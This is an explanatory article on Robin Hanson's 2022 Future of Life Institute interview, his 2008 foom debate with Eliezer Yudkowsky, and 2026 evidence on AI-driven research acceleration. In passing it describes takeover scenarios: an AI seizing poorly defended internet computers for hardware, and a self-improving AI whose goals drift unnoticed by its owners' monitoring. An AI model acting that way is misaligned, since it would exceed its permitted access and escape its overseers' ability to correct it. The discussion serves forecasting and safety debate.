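# Robin Hanson's case for slow, economics-driven AI progress in his Future of Life Institute interview

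## The interview and the debate with Yudkowsky behind it

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that artificial intelligence will keep improving at about the same rate as it has since the 1950s, and that no single AI project is likely to leap far ahead of the rest of the world. He explained this view to Gus Docker in a 52-minute interview on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. The episode, *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

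Hanson saw seventy years of fairly steady gains in computer hardware and, at a similar rate, in algorithms. Most of the gains were small, and most helped only with particular kinds of work. He told the Future of Life Institute that the straightforward forecast is for similar rates to continue for a long time. He allowed that something could break the trend, but people had forecast such a break many times and it had not happened.

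Docker began with Hanson's career and then asked why he disagreed with the many people around him who expected rapid progress. They then discussed whether AI progress is worth measuring and when to start work on safety. They turned to the history of computing at minute 29 and a possible break from trend at minute 40. In about the last eight minutes, they compared the AI boom of the 2010s with earlier ones and discussed what economic data would reveal a real change.

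Hanson had once believed one of those forecasts. Around 1982, while he was a graduate student at the University of Chicago, first in philosophy of science and then in physics, he came across articles by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. They described Eurisko, a program that worked by rules of thumb and could rewrite those rules, including the ones it used for rewriting. The press was promising that AI would soon transform jobs and the economy. Hanson, by his own description "young, naive even, and impressionable", left in 1984 with two master's degrees and went to Silicon Valley to join in. He worked there as a computer researcher until 1993 and then became an economist.

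Hanson worked out his reasons for doubting a sudden break long before the interview, in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, mostly in November and December 2008. Yudkowsky was an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

"Foom" means a very fast rise in an AI's abilities through recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research even better. Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours. A local takeoff is a foom inside one project, which leaves the rest of the world far behind. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to the "local" part. Both men were arguing about what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI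 that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, puts the threshold for AGI at the level of a human professional.

### UberTool and Engelbart's team

Hanson opened with a thought experiment about tools. One kind of tool helps people improve another, which may help them improve a third, and sometimes the chain loops back to the first. When the loop is short and each tool helps a lot in improving the next, the whole set can improve quickly. These bursts of improvement usually run out, and Hanson counted at most three in human history that were big and long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

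In one thought experiment, a venture capitalist reads the business plan of a company called UberTool. The company has picked a set of tools that improve each other. It plans to keep nearly all the improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. What would persuade the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working?

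The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build such a fast-improving set of tools. He led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but it was a small group with a long head start on the most powerful invention of the century, and it planned to use its tools to build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools.

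Hanson doubted that Engelbart had merely missed a few key ideas. He thought that even a trip forward in time to see modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate slowly across a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool's plan is not reasonable, it is reasonable to expect a small team's AI, or a single AI, to improve itself until it takes over the world.

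This evidence is only suggestive. It is one case, though Hanson chose it because it seemed the most favourable to the other side. It also concerns people using better tools, and Yudkowsky replied that a mind rewriting itself is a different kind of thing.

### Why Yudkowsky expected one system to run away

Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure with a number from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of further splits that each split causes. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago finished the 57th layer of their uranium pile and brought *k* to 1.0006. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 the reaction would have died away.

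Yudkowsky used *k* loosely, for the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. His example of a low *k* was a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, set to speed up its own code. If the first pass makes it 20% faster and it spends the time saved looking for more gains, the next pass brings the total to 24%, the one after to 24.8%, and the sum 1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + … never exceeds 1.25. Yudkowsky also used Eurisko, the program that had drawn Hanson into AI, as an example of a foom that stalled. It went further than the compiler, since it could change even the rules that changed its rules, and it won a tournament of the war game *Traveller* before it too stopped improving.

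On this account, Engelbart's *k* was low for two reasons. Most of the work of writing or inventing happens in parts of the brain that a word processor cannot improve, so an apparent gain of 20% may really be 2%. His team also depended on the outside world for nearly all the technology it used. If a group makes only 1% of the progress it depends on, a 50% improvement in its own methods speeds up that progress by half a percent.

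Hanson, unsatisfied, asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than one in 1950. He also asked why only changes to a mind's design should be called "recursive", since many past inventions had widened the range of things people could deliberately improve. Yudkowsky replied that the gain that matters is the one that goes back into making better tools, and that office work mostly doesn't involve making them.

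His positive case was roughly that evolution built the human brain, and brains built science and technology, but technology has barely touched the brain's own design. The people who made all of recorded history therefore had nearly the same brain design, whereas an AI could change its own. If an AI that stores its memories one way is asked to find a better way, it can install the new method and think better when it takes on the next problem.

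Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. If you spend the interest each year, the total interest you receive grows in a straight line, *y = mt*. If you reinvest it, growth depends on what you already have, *dy/dt = my*, and the solution is the exponential *y = e^(mt)*. He argued that human knowledge already grows in roughly the second way, even with the thinkers held fixed. If the results also improved the thinkers, the process should either stall or explode. A smooth, moderate rise would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

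That last step is weaker than it sounds. Yudkowsky himself said that one could not really solve such equations to describe a self-improving AI, and even simple versions do not force a choice between stalling and exploding. If growth follows *dy/dt = y^a*, any value of *a* between 0 and 1 gives growth that continues without exploding, and that is a wide range rather than a keyhole. He could answer that a process running at computer speed might still look explosive to people, but that would be a different argument, about speed.

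Yudkowsky also drew evidence from biology. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and our line split from the chimpanzees' only a few million years ago. Evolution, a blind process, had evidently not met steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, and he saw no reason why an intelligent designer would. Hanson asked whether any published research had established this. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether anyone had looked, but thought the rough comparison of brain sizes was good enough for his purpose.

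Yudkowsky saw other routes to rapid gains besides self-improvement. A slowly improving AI might take over the internet's poorly defended computers and gain thousands of times more hardware. Processors already ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times, so a working design might think far faster than people from the start. He expected the sharpest jump when an AI became able to do AI theory as human researchers do.

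### Why Hanson expected improvements to spread

None of this shows that one project would leave the others behind. Hanson listed the conditions that determine how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. One is lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. If quality depends on a few crucial choices, whoever gets them right can win by a lot. Information leaks narrow the lead because rivals copy the leader. Shared standards also narrow it by making copying easier, as does trade by giving suppliers a share of the winner's gains.

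Hanson read history as a trend towards smaller leads. Early humans left chimpanzees far behind because a better brain could spread only by descent, so chimpanzees couldn't copy it. Farming and industry spread between peoples by imitation and talk as well as by conquest, which limited what the pioneers gained. He asked what barrier would keep one AI's discoveries from reaching the other AIs.

Yudkowsky answered that AIs would be more like separate species. Two programs that each form their own concept of an apple in effect store it in different private languages, and programs with different designs differ even more. In 2008 developers could download data, but they could not buy part of another system's understanding and plug it in. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to a system written differently, so gains would stay and compound in the AI that made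 them. Even if AIs learned to trade improvements, humans could not install them.

Hanson thought this reflected the habits of researchers rather than the nature of the technology. New inventions usually appear in a jumble of incompatible forms and then settle on a standard, after which firms compete over small variations. Commercial software developers try much harder to match standards than academics and visionaries, who neglect compatibility. Loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their work. He also thought a good learning design would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge to succeed, and that no single project was likely to produce it. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to suddenly produce a town that outdoes New York, because a city's success depends on getting a great many details right. He thought the same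 was true of minds.

Yudkowsky summarised the future Hanson had in mind, warning that he might be caricaturing it. In this future, many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and together they can do more than any person, though no single one can. The whole economy speeds up with them, including its owners and suppliers. Hanson believed that the world economy's growth had sped up sharply several times, with farming and with industry, and that after the next such change the economy might double every week to month. He expected the gains to spread well beyond whoever got there first.

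### Two ways of forecasting

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as evidence. The outside view forecasts from similar past cases, while the inside view forecasts from the details of the case at hand. Hanson leaned on the outside view and on ideas that economists had tested for decades on other kinds of growth. He wrote that it is easy to invent new theories about the distant future, and that we should test them on familiar cases, where there are facts to check them against.

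Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems that resemble earlier ones, such as guessing when a project will finish, but he thought it failed when the underlying causes change. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, came from engineers thinking at human speed, and he saw no reason for the same rate to hold if they thought a million times faster. For such cases he wanted a "weak inside view", which meant thinking through the causes and drawing rough conclusions only where the evidence strongly favors one side.

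Hanson and Yudkowsky each pointed to a gap in the other's method. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed, and Hanson granted that for some observers it might have been impossible. Hanson asked what the theory of self-improvement had ever predicted correctly. He took the theory to imply that writing and scientific thinking had set off the great accelerations of the past, and objected that few early farmers could write and that writing did little for farming. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into the theory, which answered the objection but left little history to test the theory against.

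Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their heated exchange suggests. Both thought machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Both found long historical trends suggestive, but not strongly so. Hanson thought there was a 25% to 50% chance that his own series of growth spurts would not continue. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-built AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

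The two debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. According to LessWrong's overview page, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the debate covered the same themes as their earlier dispute. The book reprints it, along with a 2013 technical report in which Yudkowsky worked out his side at greater length.

### From foom to "a deviation in rate or generality"

In the 2022 interview, Hanson discusses "a deviation in rate or generality", by which he means an innovation that is much lumpier than any so far and either works across many more tasks or lets further innovations pile up much faster. He says he has heard about this scenario more than any other over the decades, but he doesn't mention Yudkowsky or use the word "foom".

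Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a passage from Hanson's book on brain emulation about the "local intelligence explosion" that some people foresee. In this scenario, a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds and applies one big innovation in the design of its AI. This is the UberTool scenario with software in place of tools. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), Hanson gave his reasons for doubting a "hard takeoff", another name for a foom.

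The newer phrase is broader than the old one, however. If AI progress sped up sharply in a dozen companies at once, with each copying the others, that would be a deviation in rate, and Hanson's forecast of steady progress would be wrong. But it would not be a local takeoff, so his side of the 2008 argument could still be right.

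## The historical record: steady progress, repeated booms and doubts about a sudden takeoff

Hanson's forecast of steady progress depends on his reading of the history of computing. He told the Future of Life Institute that hardware improved at a steady rate even though engineers kept changing the technology, for instance by making many processors work in parallel. A steady rate can still produce enormous change. Hanson's rough figure of a doubling every two years comes to a factor of about 34 billion over seventy years.

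Hanson said that algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow, had kept up with hardware, and gave the example of inverting a matrix, a basic operation in scientific computing. He named no study to support this. He found the match surprising because a vast industry works on better chips and nothing comparable works on better algorithms.

### Why cheap computers lead to better software

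Hanson's explanation is that programmers can't try many methods until computers are cheap enough. Running an algorithm takes a fixed amount of computation plus an amount that grows with the size of the problem, and some methods that do well on large problems have a very large fixed amount. Suppose one method takes *n*³ steps to solve a problem of size *n*, while another takes a billion steps to set up and then *n*² more. Near *n* = 1,000, both take about a billion steps. At *n* = 10,000, the first takes a trillion steps and the second takes 1.1 billion, about 900 times fewer.

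With only 100 million steps, the first method can solve problems up to about *n* = 460, while the second can't finish its setup. With a trillion steps, the first reaches *n* = 10,000 and the second almost a million, so cheaper hardware has made the second method worth finding.

If software progress follows hardware progress, an AI rewriting its own software would soon need more hardware to test its ideas. That makes it less likely that a single machine could become dominant by thinking alone. But it also makes the steady trend less certain to continue, because a surge of spending on hardware should speed up both.

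Hanson allowed for some lumpiness. In a given two years the gain might be a factor of 3, or only 1.5, instead of the usual 2. Counted in doublings, tripling in two years is about 1.6 times the usual pace. Twice the usual pace would mean quadrupling in two years, which is outside the range he described. He considered most gains narrow, with a few exceptions, such as ways of sorting a list, that were useful almost everywhere. He saw the same pattern in railways and nuclear reactors.

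### Booms, contrarians and long odds

People have repeatedly forecast a break from the trend. Hanson counted a burst of excitement and worry about AI roughly every thirty years: in the 1910s, the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1980s and 1990s, and again in the 2010s.

He also warned that a small group with an unusual belief tends to sound better informed to outsiders than its doubters do, because the believers study the subject full time while the doubters have other things to do. His example was people who think the official account of the 9/11 attacks is false. He said that contrarians are usually wrong, and that each new group has reasons why it is the exception. Docker suggested that earlier forecasters might have had less data or thought less clearly. Hanson agreed that some contrarians have better evidence than others, but wanted to start from the low rate at which they turn out to be right.

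Hanson reasoned that if five earlier groups had been wrong, the chance that the latest was right might be no more than one in five, which could still deserve attention. Later in the interview, he put the chance that UFOs are alien craft at about one in a thousand and said fast AI progress was more likely than that, though he wasn't sure how much more.

A one-in-five chance is two hundred times a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the history of booms does little to show which estimate is closer to right. If every boom had a 10% chance of success, five in a row would still fail 59% of the time, so odds close to one in a thousand need some other support.

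The count of five booms is also doubtful. Nobody had an electronic computer in the 1910s or 1930s, so those booms must have been about automation in general. Only two finished booms, one in the 1960s and one in the 1980s and 1990s, involved AI in anything like the modern sense.

The dates also shift and are unevenly spaced, so the cycle is of little use for predicting when a boom will end. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, Hanson (2025) counted four cycles since 1900, in which the stock market and enthusiasm for automation rose and fell roughly together. He dated the ends of the market booms to 1929, 1973, 2000 "and soon", which leaves gaps of 44 years, 27 years and at least 25. His list no longer includes the boom of the 1910s. In the 2022 interview he had said the current boom was near its tail end, or at least past its peak, but three years later he was still waiting for it to end.

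His 2025 post makes a better argument. The "GPT" in the title stands for general-purpose technology, one that people use across the whole economy, such as steam or electricity. These took decades to have a large effect, because firms had to reorganise their work and invest in whatever else the new technology needed. Hanson expects the same of AI. He quotes the business researcher Andrew McAfee, who knows this history but thinks generative AI will have its effects sooner, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that getting economic value out of AI takes much more than easy access and use, and that many firms have found it hard.

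This claim is about the economy, however, which can lag far behind what machines can do. An AI could become much more capable within a year while most offices went on as before. The argument gives a reason to expect slow economic change, but it is barely relevant to whether a foom could happen.

### Three rare things at once

Hanson also made a separate argument against a sudden local takeoff, most compactly in 2023. He argued that it would require one very large advance rather than many small ones, that the advance would have to improve abilities across a wide range of tasks, and that one project would have to keep a powerful technique secret for a long time. Each of these is rare in the history of technology, he said, so all three together must be rarer still. For the takeoff to end in disaster, the AI would also have to become an agent with its own goals, and those goals would have to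 change radically as it grew without its owners noticing, although they would have good reason to test and monitor such a valuable system. He put the probability of the whole scenario at much less than 1%.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the three conditions are independent. If they are, and each has a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. But if a very lumpy advance, still with a one-in-ten chance, has an even chance of also being broad, and an advance that is both has an even chance of staying secret, the chance of all three is one in forty.

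The first two probably go together. A method that made AI much better at AI research would probably be lumpy and broad for the same reason, since the improved researcher could then work on everything else. Secrecy is harder to predict. A more valuable discovery gives its owner more reason to hide it, and a faster takeoff shortens the time the secret has to last. But rivals will try harder to copy a technique that works everywhere, and a large project has many employees who might leave and take it with them. Hanson's multiplication is a fair warning against stories with many steps, but it can't give a precise number.

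He made the historical case at more length that year to the writer Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (Hanania, 2023). He points out that a single innovation has usually made a modest difference to one industry or region, and that a single organisation is a small part of the world. He says an ordinary company is already a kind of superintelligence, since it can do far more than any one person, and that companies improve themselves, yet none has taken over the world.

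Hanania objected that people improve their societies immensely faster than chimpanzees do, so something much smarter than people might pull away from us too. Hanson replied that investors already look for whatever can improve fastest at the lowest cost, and fund it until the returns fall to about the level found elsewhere. This applies to smart companies too, so buying their shares is not a way to beat the market. His argument explains why enormous gains rarely go unclaimed, but it doesn't address the comparison with chimpanzees. The cleverest and dullest companies all employ people, and the difference in intelligence between those companies is tiny compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees.

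### How the 2008 predictions have aged

Yudkowsky has said that events went further in his direction than even he had argued, "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis". He had told Hanson that complex designs would generalise across subjects, and he remembers Hanson thinking that AIs would need separate training for many fields. His main example is GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, which had a simpler design and handled a wider range of tasks than he had expected.

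*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, checks this sort of claim against the text of the debate. For each prediction, it compares how surprised a believer in Yudkowsky's view and a believer in Hanson's would have been by the following fifteen years. It concludes that Hanson did "a little better" overall.

Yudkowsky clearly won the argument about Cyc, the project Douglas Lenat turned to after Eurisko. Lenat's staff entered facts about the world by hand, as statements a program could reason with. Hanson thought this promising, and Yudkowsky thought it nearly hopeless. Hanson also expected AIs that could use Cyc to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing, but language models have shown that this was wrong. Yudkowsky had a smaller win in expecting AI to come before brain emulation, the computer modelling of a particular person's brain.

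Hanson did better than Yudkowsky on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996. But the current era of AI began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition system whose designers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. For the next eight years, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. Hanson also did better on whether improvements would spread. Developers settled on neural networks, mostly of one design, the transformer, so improvements to it help with speech, images and text.

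Several readers disputed that last score because two language models can't simply swap what they have learned unless they started from the same early training, and most developers train each new model from scratch. That looks more like Yudkowsky's private languages. Both sides have a point, since ideas about how to build AI spread easily between companies but the knowledge inside a finished model does not.

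It is unclear how much accumulated human knowledge matters. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. But the systems that do best across many subjects learn from a large share of everything people have written.

On GPT-3, the contributor searched the debate for Yudkowsky's prediction that simple designs would generalise widely and found only vaguer, related claims. Yudkowsky still seems to have been closer than Hanson to being right about generality. He had at least argued that an AI with human-level skill at one demanding job could learn many others, while Hanson's history of narrow gains gave little indication that one program would write code, translate and summarise law reports.

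### Has progress sped up?

All of this concerned secondary questions. The central disagreement was about what happens when AI starts to do AI research, and by 2026 there was some evidence on that. Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

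The figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

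A speed-up of 1.9 is outside the range of fluctuations Hanson described in 2022, which went up to about 1.6 times the usual pace. The figure for all developers and the bottom of the confidence interval are both within that range. He was talking about the cost of computing rather than benchmark scores, so the comparison is rough, and one fast year isn't yet a new trend. But he forecast that similar rates would continue, and the best estimate now is that they haven't at one leading company.

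METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though they thought other factors had helped start it in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how far coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, were speeding up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October the agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

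These numbers measure help with research, which is not the same as progress. Two months earlier, OpenAI itself wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it expected the overall pace to lag behind such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each supplied half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double.

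Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that it takes roughly ten times the labour, as if researchers did ten days' work each day. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated about twelve times.

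A tenfold gain in labour produces only a twofold gain in progress because hardware is a bottleneck, much as Hanson said. But Cotra concludes the opposite. Better models speed up research further, and if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam had argued in September that the loop is far too weak for that. AI already helps to improve AI, but Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculated that the effect would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the nuclear terms Yudkowsky used in 2008, that would put *k* at around 0.1 to 0.2, while a self-sustaining chain reaction needs a *k* of 1. Naam still expected very rapid progress, but he expected it to require exponentially growing resources, and he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

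He wrote this six weeks before METR's report, and said he could well be wrong. The doubling makes his picture look too calm but doesn't refute it. Even if AI made research twice as fast, each further gain could still be harder to get than the last. The pace would then level off or fall unless companies kept adding hardware. One year of data can't distinguish this from the early part of an explosion.

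### General progress, or progress on tidy tasks?

Hanson's other historical claim was that most gains are narrow. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. The agents' performance is uneven even within AI research. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI put the agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

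The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, accepts that today's models are narrow in this sense. He says GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he argues that narrow skill at AI research would be enough, because its results are general. Engineers invented the transformer to translate text, and it also proved good at producing images. Researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models now help with many other subjects. AI research also has good measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

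One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game, and in gathering the data for them. Patel answered with a study he had commissioned, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. The improvements in data came mainly from better filtering and AI-generated text. That is work for machine-learning researchers rather than experts in thousands of separate fields, and AI that is good at machine learning could do it too. The finding therefore supports Hanson less than it might seem to, although he always said that content mattered more than architecture.

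Patel's argument is persuasive about text, code and mathematics, but weaker for work where nobody can check the answer quickly. Wu's objection still holds for that work.

### One company or the whole field?

Faster AI progress would amount to a local takeoff only if a single project left everyone else behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both report growing help from their agents, and METR found some acceleration across developers as a whole. So far this resembles Hanson's picture of rivals improving side by side more than the local takeoff Yudkowsky describes.

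Hanson's argument looks weakest on secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and no change in the underlying pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when models the company had not released are included. Anthropic told METR that it was withholding information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its discoveries would therefore be useful to rivals, as Hanson would expect, but the rivals don't have them for the moment.

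The public also did not get the company's full view. In August Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. That review came out in November, almost four months after the models it covered. Rivals and governments can tolerate such a delay if a decisive lead takes years to build, but not if it takes the weeks or hours Yudkowsky proposed for foom.

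## Projections and analogies: centuries of work, brain emulations and when to begin safety research

In his Future of Life Institute interview, Hanson explained how he estimates when machines will be able to do nearly everything people do. He asks how far they have come in the past twenty years and how many times that distance remains. If five times that distance remains, the rest will take a century at the same pace. He offered five only as an example, and his own estimates had come out at several centuries.

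Hanson would mark the transition at the point where computers and software receive as much of the world's income as human workers do. Most income now pays people for work, mostly mental work, and the small share that goes to computers and software has grown slowly. When Docker asked whether that was his date for AGI, Hanson answered that he had not been talking about AGI. He was projecting that fairly specialised systems would slowly take over paid work.

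Economists can measure when computers earn half of the world's income, and that milestone matters to everyone who lives on wages. Hanson said people should have insurance against losing their wages by then. But income is price times quantity, and competition can make a capable machine very cheap. Pocket calculators do far more arithmetic than clerks ever did and earn almost nothing for it. Computers might likewise do most of the world's mental work long before they earn half of its income.

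### Where the centuries came from

In 2012 Hanson went to a conference on probability in AI, a subject he had worked on two decades earlier. Afterwards he guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that research in that area had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without speeding up. A few veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

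Until 2017, Hanson kept asking experts he met how far their field had come toward human ability in the previous twenty years. He wanted them to judge the field as people had defined it twenty years before, since otherwise they might pick out whatever had gone well. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20% for language processing. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping below 1%. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction problems, such as drawing up a timetable, had passed human ability before the twenty years began.

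AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, turned these answers into dates and did the same with a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (the initials stand for human-level AI) gives these medians:

| Who answered | Number of answers | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
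| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

Hanson suspected that his figure was longer because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. The 2016 answers partly support this, though only eight respondents had that much experience. Newcomers may overrate recent work, or most of the progress may really be recent, in which case a veteran's average includes many slow years. AI Impacts could not tell which explanation was right, but 67% of those who answered in 2016 said progress in their subfield was speeding up.

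Hanson's own survey contained hints of acceleration. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) at first counted one respondent who had seen it. Three of the people Hanson asked in 2015 and 2016 had also seen it, and all three dated it to the preceding few years, when neural networks were taking off. Acceleration greatly shortens the projection. A field that covers 5% of the distance in twenty years and then keeps its pace has 380 years to go. If its pace doubles every twenty years, it has about 68.

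Even if progress does not accelerate, the answers are weak evidence. Open Philanthropy objected that the respondents were only people Hanson "happened to ask". Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that he might have asked researchers who work in slow subfields or are hard to impress. There is also no unit for measuring the distance to human-level ability, and guesses of 5% and 10% give projections two centuries apart.

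When surveys asked researchers directly for a date, they tended to say forty or fifty years. Hanson still had a fair reason to distrust those answers and prefer his own question, which asked about the past twenty years of a researcher's own field and so at least drew on experience. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said that people are overconfident about anything abstract and far away, and that researchers gave much later dates when a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs. In the 2016 survey, however, the direct question and the extrapolation both gave a median of 2056.

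AI progress since 2022 counts against the projection, most of all in language. Cardie's 20% implied another 80 years from 2013, and Henry Kautz's 10%, also for language, implied another 180 from 2016. Ten years after Kautz answered, OpenAI's agents were doing some of the company's research without human help. Hanson could reply that human-level AI requires most subfields to reach human level, and that the robotics researchers gave some of the lowest figures. But his method projects each subfield separately, and language models have sped up progress in several at once, including answering questions, drawing analogies and explaining things.

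Direct forecasts have also moved away from Hanson's. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, researchers brought their median date forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though a forecast that changes this much in one year is too unstable to treat as a measurement.

### What could break the trend

Hanson expected all of this unless something else happened first, and he named three things that might. Civilisation could collapse and destroy the computer industry. Someone could make an innovation much lumpier than any so far, the possibility he had been arguing about since 2008. Or engineers could learn to build brain emulations, which he calls ems.

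As evidence against the idea that innovation comes in a few large lumps, Hanson had told AI Impacts that citations are spread among papers in much the same way in every academic field, and that the few most-cited papers get a fairly small part of the total. The performance of the best locomotives since about 1800 also rose without many large jumps. The locomotives are better evidence, because a citation records that a researcher mentioned a paper, which is a poor guide to how much the paper improved any machine.

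Hanson explains brain emulation by comparing it with moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can study the program and write a new one that does the same job, or write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one, so that the program runs without anyone having to understand it. Hanson would take the second approach with a brain.

Brain emulation would take three technologies, which Hanson listed in a talk about his book *The Age of Em*. Engineers would need cheap, fast computers that do many things in parallel. They would also need a scan of a particular brain, detailed enough to show each cell's type and which other cells it connects to. Finally, they would need a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the emulation should respond as the original person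 would. It would remember being that person, and someone would have to convince it that it was the copy.

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science writer John Horgan asked Hanson how engineers could emulate something that scientists cannot explain. Hanson answered that engineers need to understand only how each type of cell processes signals, and can ignore why that works at higher levels. He thought all three technologies would probably be good enough within roughly a century. He argued that a scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves a book, but did not strongly claim that ems would come first.

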